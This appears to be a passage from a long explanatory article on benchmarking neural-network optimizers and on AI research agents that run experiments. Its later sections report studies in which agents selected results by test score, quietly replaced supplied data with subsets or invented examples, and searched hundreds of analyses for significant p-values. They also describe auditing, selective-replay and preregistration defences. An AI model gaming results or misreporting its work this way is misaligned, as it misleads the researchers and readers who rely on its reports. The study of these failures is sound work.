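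A slightly mistuned baseline can produce a large apparent speedup, because loss falls very slowly as training grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, start from the approximate law $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing and $\alpha$ can be as low as 0.05. A small relative change in loss then corresponds to a relative change in computing $1/\alpha$ times as large, which is 20 times when $\alpha$ is 0.05. A loss that is 2% too high can therefore look like a 40% difference in computing.

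### How AdamW, Lion and Muon change the weights

AdamW is Adam with a different form of weight decay:

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

AdamW keeps weight decay out of the gradient. Each step shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) explains that if the penalty were part of the gradient, Adam would rescale it separately for each weight.

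Lion saves memory by dropping $v_t$, the running average of squared gradients. It mixes the latest gradient into a running average and uses only the sign of the result. Apart from weight decay, each step moves every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate $\eta$.

Muon updates a layer's weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of the gradients, $M_t$, whose singular value decomposition is $U\Sigma V^\top$. The matrices $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions, and $\Sigma$ holds a strength for each. Muon sets all the strengths to 1 and moves the weights by $-\eta\,UV^\top$. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, Muon moves equally far along both. It approximates $UV^\top$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW updates the input and output layers instead. Soap, Kron and Shampoo also transform gradients with matrices, so researchers group them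 with Muon as matrix-based optimizers.

### Tuning AdamW as carefully as its rivals

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters (weights). They varied the training text from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which an earlier study found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

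Papers introducing MARS, Cautious AdamW and other optimizers compared them with AdamW trained using a widely copied recipe from GPT-3, which included a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a model of about 100 million parameters, tuning only that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore show a twofold speedup over this baseline without being any better than properly tuned AdamW.

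The group tuned all eleven optimizers by coordinate descent. They started from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper and tried every listed value of one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, then moved to the next hyperparameter, and repeated the cycle until no change met that threshold. In one search for AdamW, a longer warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch lowered it to 3.263. The learning rate in that search was 0.008, 13 times the one in the GPT-3 recipe.

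Coordinate descent can miss improvements that require changing two settings together, such as the learning rate and weight decay, which act through their product. It is still much more thorough than the usual practice of tuning the new method and copying settings for the old one.

The full procedure took too much compute to run on every model. After running it in six small settings, the group retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or amount of data. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the hyperparameter values from formulas fitted to the smaller models.

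No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The matrix-based ones did best, with speedups of about 1.3 on models up to 520 million parameters. Soap's inventors had claimed 1.4, and were among the few to have tuned the baseline separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1. NAdamW, a variant of AdamW with Nesterov momentum, did about as well. The average scores on ten standard tests were 67.15 for AdamW, 66.98 for Muon and 66.70 for NAdamW.

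The 1.1-fold speedup at the largest size counts only tokens, not the extra time that matrix-based optimizers need per step. Wen and colleagues chose this measure because others had cut that extra time to less than 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel the whole speedup.

### Why equal settings can be unfair

The best weight decay, like the best learning rate, differs between optimizers. Wen and colleagues found that Lion worked best with a weight-decay coefficient of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so using either value for both would handicap one of them.

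A rough calculation explains most of this difference. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, analyze a simplified case in which gradients are pure noise. AdamW's average cancels much of the noise, so its typical step is

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}},$$

or about $0.23\,\eta$ when $\beta_1 = 0.9$. Lion's step is always $\eta$. To move the weights as far as AdamW does, Lion needs a learning rate about 0.23 times as high. Keeping the shrinkage $\eta\lambda$ the same then requires a $\lambda$ about 4.4 times as high, which turns AdamW's 0.1 into 0.44.

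In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a variant of Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls, and measured how much of its reported gain came from using the same settings for both optimizers. With shared settings, the variant appeared to be 1.52 times as compute-efficient as ordinary Muon. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each, the factor was 1.03.

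The shared setting had too much weight decay for both methods. At the same nominal setting, the variant applies 73% as much decay over a whole run as ordinary Muon, so the excess hurt it less. When Xin lowered ordinary Muon's decay, most of the variant's advantage disappeared. The small advantage that remained was present with all four seeds at the smallest model size. It seemed to grow with model size, but the larger models had one seed each, and some of their best settings lay outside the range searched. The largest model used only 15 million parameters per token, so the result is better evidence about how to compare optimizers than about which one to use.

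A tuned baseline can mislead too, as it did in the original Sophia paper. Its researchers had chosen a good peak learning rate for AdamW in their own code, but that code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW need a much lower learning rate. In Wen and colleagues' setup, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW on models below 500 million parameters.

### Rankings taken before the end of training

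Many papers compare loss curves partway through training, but the ranking can reverse before the run ends. The learning rate normally falls toward the end of training, and the loss often drops sharply then. Settings that look worse before this drop may gain more from it. The group's public record of its runs, *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, notes that weight decay raises the loss early in training but improves the final result. Someone who ranked models at the halfway point would therefore tend to choose too little weight decay.

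The midpoint of a 20-billion-token run also differs from the end of a 10-billion-token run, because the shorter run would already have lowered its learning rate by that point. To find out what an optimizer achieves with 10 billion tokens, a researcher must plan a run of that length.

The amount of training data can also change the winner. Muon did best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times or more. Researchers who test only one amount can therefore determine the winner by which amount they pick, even if they tune every optimizer well.

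### A second careful benchmark with a different order

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published a comparison on the same scale, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models with 124 million to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU hours. On the largest models, AdEMAMix and MARS clearly outperformed every other optimizer, including Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower running average of the gradient to AdamW. MARS is designed to reduce the noise in the gradient.

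The two benchmarks disagree about MARS, which lost to Muon in one and beat it in the other. Wen and colleagues never tested AdEMAMix, so the benchmarks don't conflict over it.

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size, measured here in tokens per update. In the experiments that Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly, the batches held about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000 to keep 128 processors busy. They argue that small batches give noisy gradients, which should favor optimizers that average the noise away, such as MARS and AdEMAMix.

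Semenov and colleagues' results don't fit that account. In their runs, MARS did poorly with small batches and improved as the batches grew. AdEMAMix led with batches of 131,000 and 262,000 tokens and, on the largest models, with batches of one million. Muon can also beat AdamW with small batches, since Qiu and colleagues found a speedup of about 1.4 with batches of 131,000 tokens.

Learning rates seem the stronger explanation. For their larger models, Semenov and colleagues used rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models and in some cases not retuned. Wen and colleagues searched more widely on models of 520 million parameters and generally found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008. In one of their comparisons, doubling Soap's learning rate erased its lead over MARS. A fourfold difference could easily change the order, but the best rate also depends on the data and batch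 size, so 0.001 may have suited Semenov and colleagues' setup better than it appears. Rerunning the 720-million-parameter comparison with rates up to 0.008 would test this directly.

"Muon" also refers to more than one algorithm. Semenov and colleagues tested a basic version and D-Muon, which applies weight decay to all the weights. D-Muon was much better at every size they compared. However, they tuned a separate learning rate for Muon's matrices in the basic version but not in D-Muon. Wen and colleagues tuned that rate separately and say that it helped.

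*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the argument about batch size. The NVIDIA team trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP beat AdamW and kept working with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. The team set learning rates so that each optimizer's updates had the same typical size, a rule meant to make the comparison fair. AdamW's decline at huge batches therefore partly reflects that rule, and tuning its learning rate separately might have reduced the decline.

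### Carrying settings over to larger models

Qiu and colleagues dispute that Muon's gain shrinks as models grow. They argue that large models take too much compute to tune, so researchers tune small models well and then carry the settings over to large ones badly. They tuned AdamW and three matrix-based optimizers (Muon, Soap and Shampoo) on a model of 190 million parameters, then used scaling rules to set the hyperparameters for models of up to 1.4 billion. The matrix-based optimizers were each about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size.

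Their rules concern a model's width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. For AdamW, the learning rate should fall in inverse proportion to width, so that a step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Muon's learning rate for the hidden layers should stay constant, because its updates already have a controlled size. For both optimizers, the best shrinkage per step, $\eta\lambda$, falls in inverse proportion to width.

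Now suppose a researcher doubles the width, adjusts the learning rates correctly and keeps the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ fixed, as many people do:

| | Learning rate $\eta$ | Coefficient $\lambda$ | Shrinkage $\eta\lambda$ | Best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | halved | unchanged | halved | halved |
| Muon | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | halved |

AdamW happens to get the right amount of shrinkage, while Muon gets twice as much as it should. The error grows with model size, so anyone who doesn't notice it will conclude that Muon works less well on larger models.

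Qiu and colleagues produced that conclusion themselves by changing how they set the hyperparameters. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed as the models grew, the gain quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings with a rule that works for AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. They also checked their preferred settings on the larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and found no improvement for any of the four optimizers.

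This criticism applies to the benchmark by Wen and colleagues at its largest size. Their formulas adjusted AdamW's learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size, but only Muon's learning rate. They could therefore reduce Muon's shrinkage only by making its steps smaller as well. They also ran a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. Muon, the newer method, was therefore tuned less than AdamW at this size, which is unusual.

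Wen and colleagues left Muon's weight decay alone because, on the smaller models, a single value had always come within 0.0064 of the best loss. By Qiu and colleagues' conversion, a difference of that size corresponds to about 4% of the computing at a loss of 3. That is a large share of a 10% gain, but too little to explain the difference between 1.1 and 1.4. Qiu and colleagues also trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, so their result doesn't show that the gain persists with longer training.

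The 2026 sequel by Wen, Dang and colleagues partly supports the critics. Ordinary Muon still gained only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. The group then replaced weight decay with a rule called Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update. With this change, Muon's speedup over AdamW was 1.2 to 1.3 and rose with longer training. The best learning rate also changed less as models grew, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4. This supports the view that poor control of the weights' size, rather than the matrix step itself, had held Muon back.

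Adam can use Hyperball too, so Muon doesn't account for the whole improvement. On a public benchmark that counts training steps to a fixed loss, AdamW needed 5,625 steps and Adam with Hyperball needed 4,875. The sequel also reports a lower loss for Muon with Hyperball than for AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the group picked both sets of hyperparameters by hand, a practice the first paper had criticized.

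*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives a different estimate, that Muon reduces compute by a factor of 1.55, with an interval from 1.49 to 1.63. The interval comes from resampling the best completed runs, so it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of settings, which changed the estimate from 1.1 to 1.4 in other work.

Developers of large models have adopted Muon while the dispute continues. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2 and GLM-5 among the models trained with it, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V4. The developers' choice is some evidence that Muon works at full scale, but it doesn't measure Muon's speedup over a well-tuned AdamW.

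### Tokens, time and trials

An optimizer that needs fewer tokens can still take longer. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 settings each of AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW's average loss over the run was 3% to 7% lower on language. The optimizer itself took 56% to 70% of the training time with the standard Muon code, compared with 6% to 9% with AdamW. Faster code or larger models would reduce Muon's share, so the equal-time result applies only to this setup.

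A small search also hurt Muon's results more than AdamW's. With one randomly chosen setting out of the 23, Muon's average loss over the run was 13.7% above its best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten settings, the gap was 0.7% for Muon and 0.1% for AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may come from how well each list covered the good settings. They also selected settings by the average loss over a short development run, which rewards fast early progress.

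Lower loss may not mean better performance in later use, either. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that whether Muon or AdamW does better after fine-tuning depends on how much data the model was pretrained on.

### Letting someone else do the tuning

In most of these comparisons, the people who tune the optimizers also report the winner. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) designed the AlgoPerf competition to separate these jobs. Entrants submit a training algorithm, and the organizers run it. The score depends on how quickly the algorithm reaches a fixed target on tasks such as translation, speech recognition and image classification, all on the same hardware.

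Under the external-tuning rules, an entrant declares either one search space for all the tasks or a list of five settings. The organizers then run five trials per task, spread evenly over the space, and score only the fastest. They do this five times with different seeds and take the median of the five results, so an entry has to reach the target in at least three of the five rounds. An entrant therefore can't keep tuning the new method until it wins, or stop tuning a rival early.

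An entrant with only five trials needs a well-targeted search space. If the trials were independent random draws, about 45% of the space would have to be good for each task to give the entrant a 95% chance of finding a good setting for that task.

Under the self-tuning rules, the organizers do no tuning. An entry either uses the same hyperparameters everywhere or adjusts them during training, and any time spent adjusting them counts toward its training time. The first competition gave these entries three times as long to finish.

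Entrants know the main tasks in advance and could tune their settings to them. To discourage this, the organizers also run modified versions of the tasks, for example with a different normalization layer. An entry that fails on a modified version loses its score on the original task. In the external-tuning contest, five of the eleven algorithms, including the organizers' own baseline, lost their score on a molecule task this way.

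### What the competition found

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first round, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won under external tuning. It trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a version of NAdamW that the organizers had tuned for these rules. Its lead over the runner-up was only about 2%. It won mainly because it reached the target on most of the eight main tasks, though it was the fastest on only two.

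Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the usual falling learning rate with an average of the weights, won under the self-tuning rules. It was on average about 8% faster than the baseline for those rules, which no other entry beat. These averages treat a failed run as if it had reached the target just after time ran out, so they understate the effect of failures.

The Shampoo result is good evidence that matrix-based optimizers can save time as well as steps, because the organizers timed every entry on the same hardware, with the same number of trials, against a baseline tuned for those rules. However, the models were moderately sized, and the first round included a translation model but no language model of the kind that Wen and colleagues trained. Repeating the test at the scale of a modern language model would take a great deal of computing time, since scoring one externally tuned entry already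 took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round with 13 self-tuning entries, newer hardware and an added language-modeling task. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching the target on six of nine tasks. The organizers did no tuning for this ranking, so each entry depended on the constants its submitter had chosen.

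### What an entrant can still influence

The second-place entry in 2026 was named AdEMAMix but was in effect AdamW. Its submitter had set the slow average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average never had much effect. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth. A reader who saw only the names and scores would have credited AdEMAMix with the result of a well-tuned AdamW, much as they would credit Adam with the result of a run whose huge $\epsilon$ made it behave like momentum.

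Entrants can also gain from better constants and faster code. Two versions of Muon finished far apart, and the organizers traced the difference by changing one thing at a time:

| Software | Implementation | Hyperparameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | standard | first entry's | 0.285 |
| PyTorch | standard | first entry's | 0.297 |
| PyTorch | work shared among GPUs | first entry's | 0.314 |
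| PyTorch | work shared among GPUs | second entry's | 0.423 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the hyperparameters. Nobody counts the computing time an entrant spends finding good constants before submitting, so a team with more hardware or experience has an advantage under either set of rules. Entrants may also choose a batch size for each task.

The rules themselves affect which algorithm looks best. The organizers ran 100 settings for each of four algorithms and scored their speed, so that 1 corresponds to reaching the target exactly at the time limit:

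| Algorithm | Best single setting for all nine tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 |

NAdamW does best if every task must use the same setting, but Muon is clearly ahead if a researcher can tune for each task. DiLoCo, which periodically applies momentum to the combined result of several AdamW steps, had the highest expected score with five trials or fewer. The right-hand column takes the best of 100 runs on each task, so it favors algorithms whose results vary widely. The organizers also chose the search spaces and estimated when some unfinished runs would have reached the target.

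The choice of target score can also change the ranking. Muon's better entry came sixth in 2026, often just missing the required score, but it came first when the organizers made every target 12% easier. Entrants can't choose the target, but members of the group that runs the benchmark submitted some of the algorithms. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says that the first competition barred some entrants, such as the group's chairs and their organizations, from winning prize money. MLCommons publishes all the code and training logs, so a reader who thinks a target is too strict can score the entries against an easier one without training anything.

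## AI agents that run experiments and select which to report

The AlgoPerf rules separate the tuning from the person who wants an algorithm to win. An AI research agent usually works without that separation. The agent is a language model that uses a computer to read files, write and run code, look at the results and decide what to try next. One agent may design the experiments, run them, choose which results to report and write the paper.

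An agent can run far more trials than a person would because each one takes it little effort. The way it selects results can also be harder to inspect. Sometimes a line of code keeps the run with the highest score, and anyone who has the code can check it. Often the model itself chooses which result to report, and it may choose differently next time. The software around the agent can save every command and output automatically, so keeping a complete log takes almost no extra work. But a log covers only one session, and the person who started that session can delete it and start another, as can the deceptive demon that Cooper and colleagues imagine.

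### Reversing the test scores

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a research task into a finished paper. The researchers invented the task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it before. The systems had to build a classifier that accepts or rejects a sequence of colored shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

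Both systems try several candidate experiments and pick one to develop or report. A careful researcher would pick by validation score and look at the test score only afterwards. To test whether the systems did this, the researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects, all ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that ignores test scores should choose the same candidates from both versions. Each system chose 200 times from each version.

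| Candidate's rank on validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced both systems, The AI Scientist v2 much more than the other. It never picked the weakest candidate from the original sets, but picked it about half the time once that candidate had the best test score.

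Avoiding a candidate that does well in validation and badly on the test data can be reasonable, because the gap might indicate a bug. But a test score that helped to choose the winner tends to be too high, as does the best validation score in a search. The experiment doesn't measure the size of this error. With its 10,000 test examples, picking the luckiest of five equally good candidates would add only about half a percentage point to the score. Trying hundreds of candidates on a small test set would inflate the score much more. Developers can prevent this by hiding the test scores until the system has chosen.

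The systems made other choices that could change a conclusion. When asked to pick four of 20 datasets, The AI Scientist v2 took 18% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the list also gave the best earlier score on each dataset, that share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but in 82% of its selections it took the first four on the list. It also reported only one of two equally valid metrics whenever that metric came first in the instructions. Whoever writes the task description could therefore steer Agent Laboratory's choice of datasets and metrics by changing the order in which they appear.

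In another test, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the examples wrong labels, so that a classifier could legitimately score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs, without having trained on the test data. In these and some other runs, it replaced the supplied data with a subset or with examples it made up, and its papers did not always mention this.

### Auditing the paper, the logs and the code

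Luo and colleagues then asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four faults: badly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection by test score. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Gemini was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

When the fault was selection by test score, giving the auditor the logs and code raised the share of faulty projects it caught from 32% to 67%. False alarms stayed about the same, at 25% and 27% of the sound projects. This is a large improvement, but papers still shouldn't be rejected automatically, because if one in ten had this fault, only about 22% of those the auditor flagged would have it, even with the logs. A journal could use such an auditor to decide which logs a person should read. Newer models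 would probably do better, but faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than the ones in this test, some of which the researchers planted by editing code and logs.

### Compelling findings in data with no effect

Selection can also happen inside the model's own reasoning, with no separate scoring step to test. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) studied this in statistical analysis, where researchers usually summarize a result with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant, so when there is no real effect, an analysis fixed in advance should still give a significant result about 5% of the time.

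Researchers simulated 100 trials of an invented employment program that had no effect on any outcome, with 2,000 participants in each trial. They gave the data to AI agents and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", leaving the agents to choose the outcome, the group of participants and the details of the regression. They also told the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

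There were nine outcomes, each measured twice. If these 18 measurements were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of datasets, even without any subgroup analysis. Three of the four agents said they had run a median of more than 300 tests.

The analyses Luna chose were sound on their own, giving false positives only 4% to 6% of the time when the researchers ran them on new simulated data with no effect. The excess false positives came from Luna choosing an analysis after seeing which ones gave significant results. The researchers also took data from three published economics studies and either shuffled the real treatment or added a fictitious one. Luna again chose analyses this way and reported significant results in 94% to 100% of these datasets, depending on the study.

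In another setting, the researchers gave agents the data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared employment at fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. This time they asked the agents outright for the "most statistically compelling finding". Sonnet explicitly refused to lead with it in 97% of runs and used nearly the same analysis each time, while the GPT agents almost never refused.

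Sonnet behaved almost the same way after the researchers disguised the data, which suggests it wasn't just repeating a known analysis, although it mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of its runs. The blunter request may have prompted the refusals, or the narrower question may have given Sonnet an obvious default analysis, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. An agent that refused to cherry-pick here had reported a significant finding in 74 of 100 datasets that contained none.

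### Selective replay

Unlike a person, an AI agent can analyze a dataset again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this in a four-step method, called selective replay, to measure how much an agent's choice depended on the result.

1. The agent analyzes the full data, chooses an analysis and reports its p-value, $u$. It also saves a program that repeats only that analysis on any dataset with the same columns.
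2. The researcher draws many smaller random subsets of the data, runs the saved program on each and sorts them into two piles. Subsets with a p-value of $u$ or less go in the favorable pile, and the rest go in the other.
3. The researcher restarts the agent on subsets from both piles, with the original prompt, and records how often it chooses the original analysis again. Call this frequency $a_1$ for the favorable pile and $a_0$ for the other.
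4. The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}.$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If there is no real effect, a fraction $u$ of datasets will give a p-value of $u$ or less. The agent chooses this analysis in a share $a_1$ of those datasets and a share $a_0$ of the others. The corrected value is the chance of a p-value this low, given that the agent chose this analysis. If the agent chooses it equally often in both groups, the corrected value equals the original p-value.

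On the minimum-wage data, Luna reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis again in 12.6% of favorable subsets and 7.2% of the others, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. The researchers call the ratio of the corrected p-value to the original the selection multiplier.

| Agent | Chose the analysis again, favorable subsets | Chose it again, other subsets | Multiplier | Reported p-value | Corrected p-value |
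|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Selection was far stronger in the simulated employment trials. Luna almost never returned to its original analysis when the result was unfavorable. Where the researchers could estimate the multiplier, its median was 19, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. Selective replay reduced Luna's false alarm rate from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated data, and from 97% to 5.9% on the three real datasets combined.

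Reading the final analysis would not have revealed the selection. In the minimum-wage study, a stronger model reviewed Luna's analyses with the results removed and judged 98.5% of them free of major errors. To detect the selection, a reader would need to see the alternative analyses, just as they would need to see the alternative models when someone has picked a model for its explanation.

The agents' own corrections were a poor substitute. Sol counted 26 versions of its minimum-wage analysis and applied a standard adjustment for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But in replays on subsets of the data, it counted from 6 to 194 tests, so the size of the adjustment depended on the path the agent took. In the trials with no effect, most agents included such an adjustment somewhere in the report, but none submitted the adjusted value as its main result.

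### What replay requires and what it misses

Selective replay requires the original data, prompt and supporting files, the saved program, and the same model with the same tools and settings. It also requires money for hundreds or thousands of new runs. The minimum-wage study used 3,000 replays for Luna alone. A reader who has only the paper can't run a replay, and even a reader with everything else depends on the model's provider to keep it available. Luo and colleagues had to replace part of The AI Scientist v2 because the provider of its default model had withdrawn that model.

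The subsets also have to look like real datasets. In early tests, agents noticed that the sample size in the data description didn't match the subset and spent time trying to reconcile them, so the researchers began editing the description to match. The method assumes that the agent selects in a similar way on small and large datasets and describes its analysis accurately. It doesn't cover time series or maps, where the observations depend on one another.

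Selective replay may have nothing to measure if the agent rarely repeats its original analysis. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, none of the 640 replays run for each trial returned to that analysis. The method then treats the finding as not significant, which means it also misses some real effects. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance found the effect 79% of the time, while selective replay confirmed the agent's finding only 49% of the time.

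For comparisons of machine-learning methods, a bigger limitation is that replay detects only choices that depend on the results. Suppose an agent compares Adam with SGD and always leaves $\epsilon$ at its default. Replay would give a multiplier of 1 and leave the p-value unchanged, although a wider search would have reversed the conclusion. Replay also requires the prompt to be fixed before anyone sees the data. If a person tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best result, replay starts from that prompt and does not detect the selection.

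### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found little sign of such behavior in two long projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a prediction model has changed. The agents had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

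The team read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In the persona project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which was instructed to check its helpers' work, caught every one. Before the runs, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would cherry-pick. The team later repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reported a negative result.

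Finding no misreporting in two projects is weak evidence that it is rare. If agents misreported in one project out of five, there would still be a 64% chance of finding none in two projects.

The agents' conclusions could still depend on a narrow search. In the second project, the agent tested six hand-designed signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one grader called "a huge leap". The other grader thought the persona results came from "post hoc choices". In their final reports, both agents cited the most lenient of their AI reviewers, although the other reviewers were much harsher.

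The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, while Gunsilius and colleagues measured whether the choice of analysis depended on its result. An agent that runs 300 tests, leads with the smallest p-value and discloses both facts on the second page would pass the first check but fail the second.

The agents also had different incentives. In the employment trials, the agent had to deliver one compelling finding, could run another regression in moments, and faced no critic before it reported. The agents in the long projects had to satisfy reviewers, including AI tools that criticized successive drafts. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which takes little work. Their experiments could take hours on several graphics cards, so trying hundreds of variants was less practical, and their broad research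 questions had no single number to push below a threshold.

These differences probably explain much of the contrast, but nobody has varied them one at a time, and the studies used different models. A direct test would be to run the same agent on the employment data with and without a hostile reviewer.

### Registering an experiment before running it

Another approach is to fix the choices before any results exist. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials in advance, and psychologists adopted the practice after many published findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes preregistration for studies in which AI agents are the subjects, such as tests of whether a language model shows a human bias. The proposal was not written for agents that act as researchers, but many of the same choices arise in their work.

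To show how much those choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number just mentioned, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse. The researcher could also have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

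Vaccaro's template asks researchers to commit to the following before they collect data:

- the exact version of the model, its settings and random seeds, and its limits on length and retries
- the full text of every prompt
- the hypotheses, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
- what to do with refusals and malformed answers
- every model and prompt variant in any robustness check, with a promise to report all of them

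Researchers may change the design partway through if they wrote down the rule for doing so in advance. They may also explore freely if they label the results as exploratory.

John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can search through many versions without leaving a trace in the paper. But low cost also makes registration easy to cheat. A researcher could try 15 prompts on several models, find one combination that shows anchoring and delete the rest. She could then register that combination, declare that she has not started collecting data, and run the experiment again. The timestamp would be genuine, and anyone could reproduce the result.

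The registered second run provides some protection, because a fluke in the pilot will probably disappear when she repeats the experiment with new random seeds. But if the effect is real and occurs only with that prompt, the second run will confirm it, and she can present it as a general fact about language models. Cooper and colleagues' random-search defence has a similar gap, since it doesn't stop anyone from choosing a convenient search range.

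In the template, Vaccaro therefore asks researchers how many prompts and models they tried during development, and whether those results shaped their hypotheses. Readers could use an honest answer to judge how far to trust the result. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if they also share their raw outputs.

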